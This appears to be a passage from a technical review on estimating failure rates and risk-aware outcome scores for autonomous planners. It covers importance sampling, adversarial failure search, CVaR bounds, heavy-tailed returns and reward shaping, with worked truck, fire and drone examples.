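An upper bound on the failure probability can reveal the problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees a bound for a finite number of weighted samples if the maximum weight is known. When no weight exceeds 0.01, 100 weighted runs with ten failures give a 95% upper bound of 0.22%, compared with 2.95% after 100 ordinary runs without a failure. When a weight of 50 is possible, even 1,000 rollouts give a bound above 100%, which is useless but not misleading. The planner has to calculate the maximum weight over all possible runs,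 because the run with the largest weight is probably one it hasn't drawn.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial or adaptive search is designed to find a failure as quickly as possible. It can show that a failure exists, how it happens and how severe it is, but not how often to expect it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, separated the two tasks. They trained a network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent under test. After training on 300,000 attempts, one agent, which controlled a simulated humanoid, fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A search guided by the network typically found a fall within 33 attempts, 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated racing car, the search was 198 times faster.

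They also used the network's predictions for importance sampling, where the savings were much smaller. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 14 times fewer runs for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Both uses assume that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct testing toward the wrong cases.

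Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 random test runs in total, 36 of the agents had never failed. An outcome score based on success and failure would have given all 36 the same score, +1. Importance sampling identified the weaker ones and led to an agent more than three times as robust.

More recent work has moved from research simulators to commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a self-driving truck in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary rollouts, but by the rule of three its collision rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

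They then tried two kinds of search. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to choose the position errors, rewarding it for probable errors and penalizing it when a run ends without a collision. This agent caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative network on the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These were far more probable under the error model and more varied than the collisions from stress testing, which tended to repeat the same pattern. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

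Neither percentage is the truck's collision rate, so a planner that scored search results as if they were ordinary rollouts would get a meaningless result. For the policy in this section, a 94.6% failure rate would give a score of almost exactly −1.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur argues that it counts as evidence only if the same search usually succeeds against unsafe systems and usually fails against safe ones. With invented success rates of 90% against unsafe systems and 10% against safe ones, one failed search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean runs of a passive test for a 0.1% failure rate. If both rates were 90%, it would provide none. A designer can roughly estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by planting known faults in the planner and checking how often the search finds them.

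### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance can help distinguish policies that have the same score but very different risks. Both use the loss, −Z. The value at risk (VaR) at level τ is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below in at least a fraction τ of runs. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − τ of runs. The table compares the rare-failure policy with one that has an even chance of winning or losing 10.

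| Measure | Rare-failure policy | Even chance of +10 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score at z* = 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| VaR at 99% | −10 (a gain) | 10 |
| CVaR at 95% | 190 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99% | 991 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 |

The VaR at 99% makes the rare-failure policy look safer, because the disaster lies outside the 99% of runs that it covers. CVaR averages the loss over the worst 1% of runs, so it includes the disaster and clearly separates the two policies. Under the rare-failure policy, a tenth of those runs are disasters and the rest are gains, so the average loss is (0.001 × 10,000 − 0.009 × 10)/0.01 = 991.

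CVaR at 99% therefore complements the score well when failures are rare. The evaluator should fix the CVaR level in advance, as with z*, since changing the level alone moves the result from 190 to 10,000. CVaR does not replace the score, because it does not measure how good ordinary runs are compared with the user's threshold. When the planner estimates CVaR from a clean batch, the result is −10 at every level, so CVaR, like the score, does not reflect the failure.

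### Bounds that hold for any distribution

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) collects upper bounds on VaR, CVaR, the mean loss and the failure probability. The bounds hold for a finite number of rollouts, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the user chooses the chance of error, δ. The rollouts must be independent, and the simulator must match reality exactly.

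For VaR, the planner sorts the n losses from smallest to largest and takes the k-th. It picks the smallest k for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability τ is below k with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Such a k exists only if n is at least ln δ / ln τ, so a 95% guarantee on the VaR at 99% requires at least 299 rollouts. If the disaster occurs in none of the 299, the planner can correctly guarantee that at least 99% of runs gain 10, but this guarantee does not account for the disaster.

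The bounds on CVaR and the mean need one more ingredient, a known worst loss. Without it, someone could always invent a distribution with a tiny probability of a loss so large that it breaks the bound. The CVaR bound in effect takes a share

ε = √(−ln δ / 2n)

of the probability away from the smallest losses, moves it to the worst loss and then recalculates the average over the worst runs. At least 15,000 rollouts are necessary before this gives any information about the CVaR at 99%. With 60,000 rollouts, of which about 60 would be failures, the bound for the rare-failure policy is about 6,000. The true value is 991.

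The mean bound is just as cautious, which matters because the sign of the score depends on the mean return. After 100 clean runs, ε is 12%, four times the 2.95% from the failure-probability bound. Showing a positive score with the mean bound would take about 1.5 million clean runs instead of 3,000. When the main worry is a rare disaster, it is much better to bound its probability and multiply by the worst loss.

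Vincent and colleagues suggest that designers with no natural worst loss can clip the losses at a chosen limit. The bounds then hold only for the clipped losses. Clipping the −10,000 at −1,000 would raise the true score from 0 to +0.82.

Tests of the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots used 100 rollouts per calculation and repeated each calculation 1,000 times. The bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The VaR and failure probability bounds were tight, but the CVaR and mean bounds were rather loose. The tests used τ = 70% and δ = 20%, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how useful the bounds are for failures that occur once in 1,000 rollouts.

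Choosing between policies requires a further correction, because the policy with the best bound may have had the luckiest rollouts. With m candidates, each bound needs an error rate of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). A dispatcher who picks the best of ten trucks would need about 5,300 clean runs per truck, instead of 3,000, to show that the chosen truck's score is above 0.

Other researchers have extended this approach. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use a small number of real robot runs to bound the whole distribution of performance. If the worst loss is known, such a bound would also give a lower limit on the outcome score at every threshold at once. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives a family of CVaR bounds, of which the one Vincent and colleagues use is a special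 case. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses sample-based bounds on the same measures to build a safe controller instead of checking a finished one.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds the CVaR of returns when the rollouts come from a simplified, faster model whose difference from the original is known. It estimates the range of returns from the largest and smallest sampled values. This is risky when disasters are rare. If 100 rollouts of the policy above included no disaster, both ends of the estimated range would be +10.

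### Failures the model cannot produce

More rollouts help only if the world model can produce the failure. Suppose a bridge on the route collapses under one truck in 1,000, but the designer left collapses out of the model. The real returns are the same as before, but every rollout returns +10, so the score is +1 whether the planner runs 100 rollouts or a million. A million rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure probability. That bound is correct for the model, but the real probability of a collapse is more than 300 times higher.

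Importance sampling does not help either, because the collapse has zero probability in the model. If a tester forces the bridge to collapse in 10% of rollouts, each collapse gets a weight of 0/0.1 = 0. Searches also miss failures outside what they vary. Warner and colleagues varied only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their searches could not have found a burst tyre. A learned world model may give the collapse some tiny probability, but if its training data contained no collapses, that probability will have little relation to how often bridges collapse.

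One partial remedy is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. Warner and colleagues did this by setting the position errors as large as the truck's safety requirements would allow, instead of matching them to a particular sensor. If a real sensor meets the requirements, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This covers sensors that are worse than expected, but not events that nobody thought of.

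Vincent and colleagues offer a margin for error, α, the most by which the simulator could understate the probability of exceeding any given loss. The planner adds α to the upper bound on the failure probability. Even a small margin has a large effect for the rare-failure policy. With α = 1%, the bound can never fall below 1%, so no number of clean rollouts can guarantee a score higher than −0.82. Vincent and colleagues suggest basing α on experience or on a comparison of simulated and real runs. But showing with real runs alone that failures are rarer than 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a designer who has that many has little need for the simulator to show that failures are rare.

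*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to get a confidence interval for a robot's average real performance. This can correct for a simulator that is often slightly wrong. It is less suited to the bridge. If a model leaves out the collapse, only real outcomes can reveal the error, and a few real runs will probably not include a collapse.

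The designer can also add the missing event with a guessed probability, but the score then depends almost entirely on the guess. A collapse probability of 0.01% gives a score of +0.82, 0.1% gives 0 and 1% gives −0.82. Telling the dispatcher the break-even point, about one collapse in 1,000 crossings, may be more useful. A bridge engineer who could not put a number on the risk might still know whether it is higher or lower than that.

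## Handling heavy-tailed returns

The bridge collapse in the last example always causes the same loss, but some failures have no typical size. A fire that gets out of control may burn a shed or a whole valley, and the next loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Such losses are heavy-tailed, so the averages used to compute the outcome score converge very slowly or not at all.

### When a partial moment is finite

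The usual model of a heavy tail is a power law. Let L be the shortfall below the threshold, z* − Z. Its tail has index a if, for large x,

P(L > x) ≈ C / x^a

where C is a constant. With a = 1.2, a shortfall ten times as large is only about 16 times less likely. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

For α above 0, the LPM of order α equals

∫ from 0 to ∞ of α x^(α−1) P(L > x) dx

For large x, the integrand is proportional to x^(α−1−a), so its integral is finite only if the tail index a is greater than the order α. The same rule applies to the UPM and the upper tail. The order-0 moment is always finite because it is a probability, the order-1 moment is finite only if the index is above 1, and the order-2 moment is finite only if the index is above 2.

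*Omega and Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Guez and Paris, 2019) derives this condition for the order-1 ratio and remarks that the finance literature ignores it. Its counterexample is the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tail index 1, so both partial moments are infinite at every threshold.

If only the LPM is infinite, the ratio is 0 and the score is −1, even for a crew that stops 99% of fires. If only the UPM is infinite, the score is +1. If both are infinite, the score is undefined.

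The planner can always compute an average from a finite batch of returns, but Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that a finite sample average does not show that the true average is finite. With a tail index of 0.85, for example, the typical LPM grows by about half each time the planner runs ten times as many rollouts, and the score drifts towards −1. If both tails have the same index below 1, the score does not converge.

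### A fire with an index of 1.2

Heavy tails can arise when losses compound. Suppose a planner sends a crew to a new wildfire. In half of the runs the crew puts the fire out at once, and the return is 100 above z*. In the other half the fire escapes with a shortfall of 10, which grows by 20% every hour, and the crew has a 20% chance of stopping it each hour. The fire is still burning after n hours with probability 0.8^n, and by then the shortfall is 10 × 1.2^n. Combining the two gives a power law with index

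a = −ln 0.8 / ln 1.2 ≈ 1.2

With the hourly jumps smoothed out, the probability that an escaped fire costs more than x is (10/x)^a, where a = 1.2. The average shortfall from an escaped fire is 10a/(a − 1) = 60. The upper partial moment (UPM) is therefore 50, the lower partial moment (LPM) is 30, and the true score is +0.25.

When the variance is finite, the error of an average over N rollouts shrinks as N^(−1/2). When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only as N^(1/a − 1) (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, 2024). This is because the largest of N shortfalls grows roughly as N^(1/a), and it moves the average by that amount divided by N. For the fire, where a = 1.2, the error shrinks as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many rollouts instead of four times as many. *Quadratic Speed-up in Infinite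 Variance Quantum Monte Carlo* (2024) gives a matching rule for ordinary simulation, in which the sample size needed for an error of ε grows as ε^(−p/(p−1)), where p is the order of a finite moment. As p approaches 1.2, the exponent approaches −6.

The table shows approximate results for the median batch.

| Rollouts | LPM | Score | Share of the LPM from the largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | +0.45 | 19% |
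| 1,000 | 22 | +0.38 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 25 | +0.34 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 26 | +0.31 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | +0.29 | 3% |
| True value | 30 | +0.25 | – |

Most batches give scores that are too high because they contain none of the enormous fires that account for much of the true average shortfall. The few batches that do contain one give scores that are far too low. In a typical batch of 1,000, the gains total 50,000 and the shortfalls about 22,400. If one more fire in that batch causes a shortfall of 30,000, the total shortfall rises to 52,400 and the score drops from +0.38 to −0.02. About 3% of batches of this size contain a fire that large. A fire chief could therefore run the same assessment twice and get scores with opposite signs.

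The usual standard error gives little warning here, because every batch yields a finite estimate of σ even though the true σ is infinite. Stan's *pareto diagnostics*, a guide from a statistical software project, includes an example with 4,000 draws from a distribution with no finite mean. The software still reported a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5.

Subsampling gives more reliable intervals by using averages over smaller parts of the batch to estimate the error of the full batch's average. According to *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (2026), it works for tail indices between 1 and 2 without an estimate of the index. The intervals still narrow at the slow rate, and the method is harder to extend to a planner that keeps running rollouts until the interval is narrow enough.

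### Do partial-moment ratios suit long tails?

Israelsen and colleagues recommend the ratio of the upper partial moment to the lower partial moment (UPM/LPM) partly because it accounts for long tails and separates gains from losses, which the mean and variance do not. They add that the mean and variance may not exist. But at order 1, the UPM minus the LPM equals the mean return minus the threshold, so both moments are finite only when the mean is finite.

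The order-1 score has an advantage over measures that use the variance. For the fire, the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio's denominator is infinite, while the true order-1 score is a finite +0.25. Separating gains from losses also helps. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of the fire's UPM is about 3%, and only the LPM is estimated poorly, so a user who gets both moments can tell which one is unreliable.

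Dividing one by the other loses this benefit. Vehtari and colleagues point out that the heavier-tailed term determines how stable a ratio of sums is. The −1 to +1 scale also hides the problem, since even a wildly wrong LPM produces a score that looks normal.

Higher-order LPMs are infinite for a wider range of tails. The order-2 LPM is infinite for any policy whose lower tail has an index of 2 or less. If the gains are bounded, as they are for the fire, every such policy has a true score of −1.

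The ratio also does not always add information about heavy tails. Benhamou and colleagues prove that it agrees with the Sharpe ratio on bell curves and, more generally, within any one family of elliptical distributions, provided that both ratios exist. Elliptical distributions are symmetric, and some have heavy tails. The case for partial moments is therefore strongest when gains and losses have different shapes, as they do for the fire.

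### Which tasks have such tails?

If a task lasts at most T steps and no reward is larger than R in magnitude, the return lies between −TR and +TR, so all its moments are finite. Even without a step limit, the doughnut truck's returns would have a light tail if every step had some fixed chance of ending the run. Unlike the fire's losses, which multiply, the truck's losses grow by a fixed 100 per step, while the chance that it is still on the road falls geometrically.

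A limit helps little if it is far beyond anything in a typical batch. Suppose the planner stops each fire simulation after 63 hours, which caps the shortfall at about 1 million. The LPM is then 27.5 and the shortfalls have finite variance, but their standard deviation is about 1,100. Estimating the LPM to within 5% would take about 2.5 million rollouts, compared with 3,600 for the bold truck. Only about one in 2,000 batches of 1,000 rollouts contains a fire that reaches the limit, so the limit leaves nearly all batches unchanged.

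Vehtari and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in importance sampling, whose weights can also be heavy-tailed. In their example, the weights always had an upper limit and a finite variance. As the number of dimensions grew, the limit moved far beyond the largest weight in a sample of 10,000, and by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical effect on the result. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes a similar point about epidemics. No disease can kill more people than are alive, but the data on deaths look as if they came from a distribution with an infinite mean.

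The clearest measured examples are in insurance and finance. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the index, including these:

| Loss | Index a |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |

These estimates are uncertain. Six of the eight banking indices were below 1, but only two significantly. The estimates also describe money lost in whole events, so they apply much more to a planner that fights fires or defends a network than to one that steers a robot across a room.

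Reinforcement-learning research offers less direct evidence because most of it does not model heavy tails. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) notes that most studies treat rewards as deterministic, since light-tailed rewards are easier to learn than transition probabilities. When rewards are heavy-tailed, learning them can take more data than learning the transitions. A planner built on the usual assumptions may therefore start its rollouts with a poor model of its largest losses.

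### Remedies and what they cost

Switching to order 0 is the simplest remedy. Half of the fires are acceptable, so the score is 0, with a 95% margin of ±0.06 after 1,000 rollouts. Halving that margin takes four times as many rollouts, however heavy the tail. But order 0 treats a shortfall of 10 the same as one of 10 million, which is a serious drawback when the largest losses are the main concern.

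Clipping the fire's shortfalls at a cap of 1,000 lowers the LPM to 20 and gives a score of +0.43, with a margin of about ±0.10. The estimate is stable but too favourable, and more rollouts will not correct it. The cap would have to be nearly 100 million to bring the LPM within 1 point of its true value, and the estimate would then be unstable again. Clipping is easy to defend if the user's loss stops at the cap, for example because an insurer pays the rest.

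Some rules compute the cap from the data, for example as √N times the sample average. An earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) found that one enormous value can raise the cap so much that other large values are not clipped. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) reports that adaptive clipping made a standard deep-learning algorithm more stable when its rewards had heavy-tailed noise. However, a bias that helps stabilize training may still make the LPM inaccurate.

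A median-of-means estimate divides the batch into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so an extreme run distorts only its own block's average. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a guarantee for this method that uses 30 blocks for 95% confidence. The method greatly reduces the chance of a very large error. Going from 95% to 99% confidence makes the error bound for the plain average of power-law losses nearly four times as large, but raises the median-of-means bound by only about 7%. The median-of-means error bound does not shrink faster than the plain average's as N grows. If only moments up to order 1.2 are finite, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than N^(−1/6) for every distribution.

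This method also biases shortfall estimates downward, so a planner that used it would usually have steady but overconfident scores. With 1,000 rollouts, each of the 30 blocks has about 33 runs and will rarely contain a large fire. The median block has an LPM of about 17, for a score of about +0.50, which is further from the truth than the score from the plain average.

The last remedy is to fit a curve to the tail and use it to estimate losses larger than any in the batch. Extreme value theory shows that, for most common distributions, the excess over a high cutoff u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

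P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and for a heavy tail ξ = 1/a. The average excess over u is β/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. The planner computes the LPM directly for shortfalls up to u, then adds the probability of exceeding u multiplied by (u + β/(1 − ξ)).

This uses the data well, but the result depends heavily on the tail index. The Hill estimator, a common way to estimate the index, averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest shortfalls to the cutoff, then takes the reciprocal of that average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the sample and checking that the estimate stays stable as k changes. With the 50 largest shortfalls from 1,000 fire rollouts, the 95% range for the index is about 0.87 to 1.53, and the corresponding score ranges from −1 to +0.44. The score range is wide, but it contains the true score and shows the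 user that the average loss may be infinite.

Researchers have used such fits to train cautious policies. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) fitted the tail of total costs to estimate conditional value at risk. In simulations that included hedging financial options, the method could outperform benchmarks that used only the observed costs, which performed quite poorly when tail observations were scarce. The method worked only for policies with few parameters. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on this work by using automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of the fitted tail risk with respect to the policy's parameters. These results support fitting a tail when large losses are scarce, but a fit cannot account for a kind of failure absent from the sample.

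Pareto smoothing replaces the largest values in the sample with typical values from the fitted curve, capped at the observed maximum. Vehtari and colleagues found it reliable for ξ up to 0.7, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.4 or higher. Their rule of thumb for the minimum sample size is 10^(1/(1−ξ)), which gives 1,000 rollouts for an index of 1.5 and a million for the fire example.

If the true limit on losses is known, the planner can include it in the fit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, use a logarithmic transformation to remove the limit smoothly, fit the tail of the transformed data and then convert back. This gives a finite average even when the fitted index is below 1, but the average then depends heavily on the limit. If the fire had an index of 0.85, capping the shortfall at 100,000 would give a score of −0.35,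 and capping it at 10 million would give −0.65.

### The largest-loss check

A planner can detect most of this trouble by dividing the largest shortfall in the batch by the sum of all shortfalls, which gives the share of the order-1 LPM that comes from a single run. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb explains that if the average is finite, this share tends to zero as the sample grows, so a plot of the share against N should fall steadily. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the check to war casualties, and the share did not approach zero however much data the plot included.

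The largest failure's share of the LPM can be compared with an equal share, which is one divided by the number of failures. In 1,000 rollouts of the bold truck, about 300 end in capture and contribute equally, so each supplies about 0.3% of the LPM. In 1,000 fire rollouts, about 500 fall short, and the largest shortfall typically supplies 11%, more than 50 times an equal share. In the batch with the 30,000-point fire, the largest shortfall supplies 57%.

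A high share does not show which kind of tail the returns have. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that for log-normal data, which have a finite mean, the share can fall so slowly that the mean looks infinite. A single rare failure also gives a share of 100%. In all these cases the LPM depends on too few runs, so the warning is still useful. A low share is weaker evidence, because the batch may have missed the large losses.

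The planner can then recompute the score without the largest loss and with that loss counted twice. For the typical batch of 1,000 fires, the score drops from +0.43 to +0.34. For the batch with the 30,000-point fire, it drops from +0.38 to −0.24, so even its sign is unreliable.

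## Comparing scores across tasks and reward scales

A dispatcher with one truck and three possible deliveries may want to choose the delivery with the highest score. A company may want to compare its trucks with its drones. Even with error-free estimates, these comparisons would be reliable only if the scores did not depend on arbitrary choices in the rewards.

### Changing the units of reward

Suppose a designer multiplies every return by a positive constant c and adds a constant b. The new return is Z′ = cZ + b, and the matching threshold is z*′ = cz* + b. The margin over the threshold becomes

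Z′ − z*′ = (cZ + b) − (cz* + b) = c(Z − z*)

Because c is positive, gains remain gains and shortfalls remain shortfalls, and each is c times its old size. At order α, this gives

UPM′ = c^α × UPM and LPM′ = c^α × LPM

The factor c^α cancels in the ratio, so the score stays the same for any steepness k.

For example, the bold policy scores −0.54 at z* = 300. If the bakery converts points to dollars at 100 points to the dollar, the returns become +6, +2 and −13 and the threshold becomes 3. The UPM drops from 150 to 1.5 and the LPM from 500 to 5, so the score is still −0.54. Someone who converts the returns but leaves the threshold at 300 gets a score of −1. With z* = 0, this mistake doesn't change the score, because zero points is zero dollars.

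The constant b has to be the same for every run, which rules out a bonus for each step.

No other rescaling preserves the order-1 score for every return distribution. Suppose a rescaling turns a gain of x into g(x) and a shortfall of y into h(y). For a policy that gains x with probability p and otherwise falls short by y, the UPM/LPM ratio changes from px / ((1 − p)y) to p g(x) / ((1 − p)h(y)). The two ratios are equal for all x and y only if g(x)/x always equals h(y)/y, so both must equal a single constant c.

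Nonlinear rescaling can therefore change even the sign of a score. Suppose a designer replaces each return with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the original sign, to stop large values from dominating a learning algorithm. The bold policy's returns become +24.5, +14.1 and −36.1, and its score at z* = 0 rises from −0.07 to +0.16. The order-0 score remains +0.40 because it depends only on whether each return is above or below the threshold.

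Using different orders above and below the threshold also breaks the invariance. If the order is α above and β below, multiplying rewards by c changes the ratio by a factor of c^(α−β). With order 1 for gains and order 2 for losses, the bold policy at z* = 0 scores −1.00 in points, −0.87 in dollars and +0.97 in thousands of dollars. Israelsen and colleagues avoid this problem with mixed units by using the same order on both sides.

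Invariance also has a drawback. The formula does not distinguish larger stakes from smaller units, which is why the bets of +2 or −1 and +20 or −10 tied earlier. In *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure*, Biagini and Pınar (2012) grant that the ratio has very good theoretical properties, but they consider its scale invariance undesirable when investors look for the best ratio a market offers. A dispatcher has a similar reason to be careful, since they cannot tell from a score whether a failed run would lose a box of doughnuts or the whole truck.

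### Reward shaping

If a truck receives a reward only on arrival, a learning algorithm may try many routes before it learns anything useful. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

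γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They also showed that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The proof relies on the extra terms cancelling. In the discounted sum, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that tasks that end also need a condition on the final term, usually that the potential is zero in every end state. All runs from the same start then gain the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies cannot change.

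Outcome assessment adds up the rewards without discounting, so the terms no longer cancel. With zero potential in the end states, the extra rewards sum to

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})]

The part in brackets depends on the route and on the length of the run.

Suppose the designer of the doughnut truck uses γ = 0.95 and gives every state on the road a potential of −2000. This is a natural choice because it is the discounted return from driving forever and losing 100 points a step. Each step that stays on the road then earns an extra 0.95 × (−2000) + 2000 = 100, and the step that ends the run earns an extra 2000.

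| How the run ends | Original return | Extra reward, discounted | Extra reward, undiscounted | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery after 4 steps | +600 | 2000 | 2300 | 2900 |
| Delivery after 8 steps | +200 | 2000 | 2700 | 2900 |
| Capture after 3 steps | −1300 | 2000 | 2200 | 900 |

The discounted column is constant, so the best policy stays the same. If the evaluator raises the threshold from 0 to 2000 to match, the bold policy's score changes from −0.07 to +0.31, although the truck drives exactly as before. Every delivery now returns 2900, however long it takes, so no threshold can express a ten-step deadline.

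If γ = 1, the part in brackets disappears, and shaping leaves the score unchanged under two further conditions. The first is that the potential is zero in every end state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires this to avoid biasing the total return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately drops the requirement. In a task that rewards only the goal, zero end potentials give every failed run the same return, so a learner gets no lasting hint about how close it came. Keeping a potential in the end states provides that hint by giving a capture near the goal a higher return than one far away, but this changes the score.

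The other condition is that if rollouts begin in different states, as the drone's did, Φ(s₀) must be the same for all of those states. Otherwise each starting state shifts the return by a different amount.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function preserve which results, using discounted returns. Only three kinds of change preserve preferences between gambles over whole runs: positive scaling, shaping with the same potential at every possible start, and changes to rewards that no run can collect. Together, these amount to multiplying the discounted return by a positive constant and adding another constant, which are the same changes that preserve the score. A much larger set of changes leaves the best policies the same.

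One change in that larger set even preserves the expected return of every action. Suppose the last step of a task gives a reward of +1 with a probability of 75% and −1 otherwise. A designer could instead give the average reward, +0.5, in every case. The value of each action would stay the same, but the score at z* = 0 would rise from +0.5 to +1 because the rewards would no longer distinguish failure from success. A reward function that includes a risk only as an expected loss is therefore unsuitable for outcome assessment, even if it works well for planning.

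The simplest protection is to train with the shaped rewards and assess with the original ones. Bahrpeyma describes shaping this way. But some systems have no original rewards. For example, their designers train them on a reward model learned from human judgements, and may retrain that model during learning. A threshold of 300 under one version of the model may then have no equivalent under the next.

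### Equal scores with unequal chances of success

Scores can mislead even when nobody has changed the rewards. Let p be the probability of success, G the average gain in successful runs and L the average shortfall in failed ones. The UPM is then pG and the LPM is (1 − p)L, so

p / (1 − p) = (UPM/LPM) × (L / G)

A score of +0.5 means that the UPM/LPM ratio is 3. It doesn't determine p, because L/G can be any positive number. Each of these three invented tasks scores +0.5 at z* = 0:

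| Return on success | Return on failure | Chance of success | UPM | LPM | Order-1 score | Order-0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +27 | −1 | 10% | 2.70 | 0.90 | +0.50 | −0.80 |
| +1 | −33 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.33 | +0.50 | +0.98 |

The second task might be a low-effort search for a missing hiker in an unlikely place, and the third a routine delivery with a small chance of wrecking the vehicle. A supervisor who expects both to succeed about three times in four would be wrong about both. If the third task's loss grows from 33 to 40, its score drops to +0.42, below that of a task that fails nine times in ten.

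The formula also shows that, among tasks with the same L/G, a higher score always means a higher chance of success. When L = G, the chance is (1 + I_O)/2, so a score of +0.5 means a 75% chance. The bold truck's average shortfall L is about 2.7 times its average gain G. With the same gains and losses, it would need to deliver in 89% of runs to score +0.5.

### Which comparisons survive?

A score of +1 (no predicted run falls short of the threshold z*) or −1 (none exceeds it) means much the same thing in every task. Rescaling the returns preserves both scores if it keeps the returns in the same order and z* is rescaled in the same way.

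The sign also has a shared meaning across tasks, though a weaker one. In both the hiker search and the routine delivery, a positive order-1 score means that the mean return is above that task's threshold. But the sign depends on how the designer weighted the rewards, as the square-root example showed.

Comparisons between values such as +0.3 and +0.6 are safest when the tasks share a reward function, an outcome and a threshold. For such tasks, *Ranking Metrics* (2026) confirms the earlier argument that improving some results without worsening any others can never lower the order-1 ratio. If two routes are identical except that one has an extra hazard, the route without it therefore scores at least as high. If one route is faster and the other safer, the ranking depends on the rewards.

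Conlon and colleagues used a comparison of this kind in their 2023 simulations. Their supply robot had to cross the cratered ground to one of three goals. It computed a generalized outcome assessment (GOA) score for each goal and drove to the highest-scoring one, choosing the nearest in a tie. In 100 attempts with fixed obstacles, it made significantly more deliveries than a robot that picked a goal at random. The scores could be compared fairly because the vehicle and the kind of task were the same for every goal. But random choice is a weak baseline, and a robot that picked the goal with the highest predicted success rate might have done as well.

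### Ranking outcomes instead of adding rewards

GOA is the main method for addressing the score's dependence on rewards. Conlon and colleagues motivate it by pointing out that arbitrarily rescaling rewards can drastically change what the original score means. If all rewards are rescaled by the same factor, adjusting the threshold is enough to correct for this. Their concern applies fully when a designer changes one reward relative to another, as designers usually do to tune behaviour.

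The rewards for their own drone show how far tuned rewards can be from what a user cares about. The drone earned 10 points for each target it visited and lost 0.01 points for each second at ground level, so crashing and lying on the ground for 20 seconds would lose it only 0.2 points. Those weights can still produce sensible flying, because a crashed drone visits no more targets, but few owners would consider a crash one-fiftieth as important as visiting a target.

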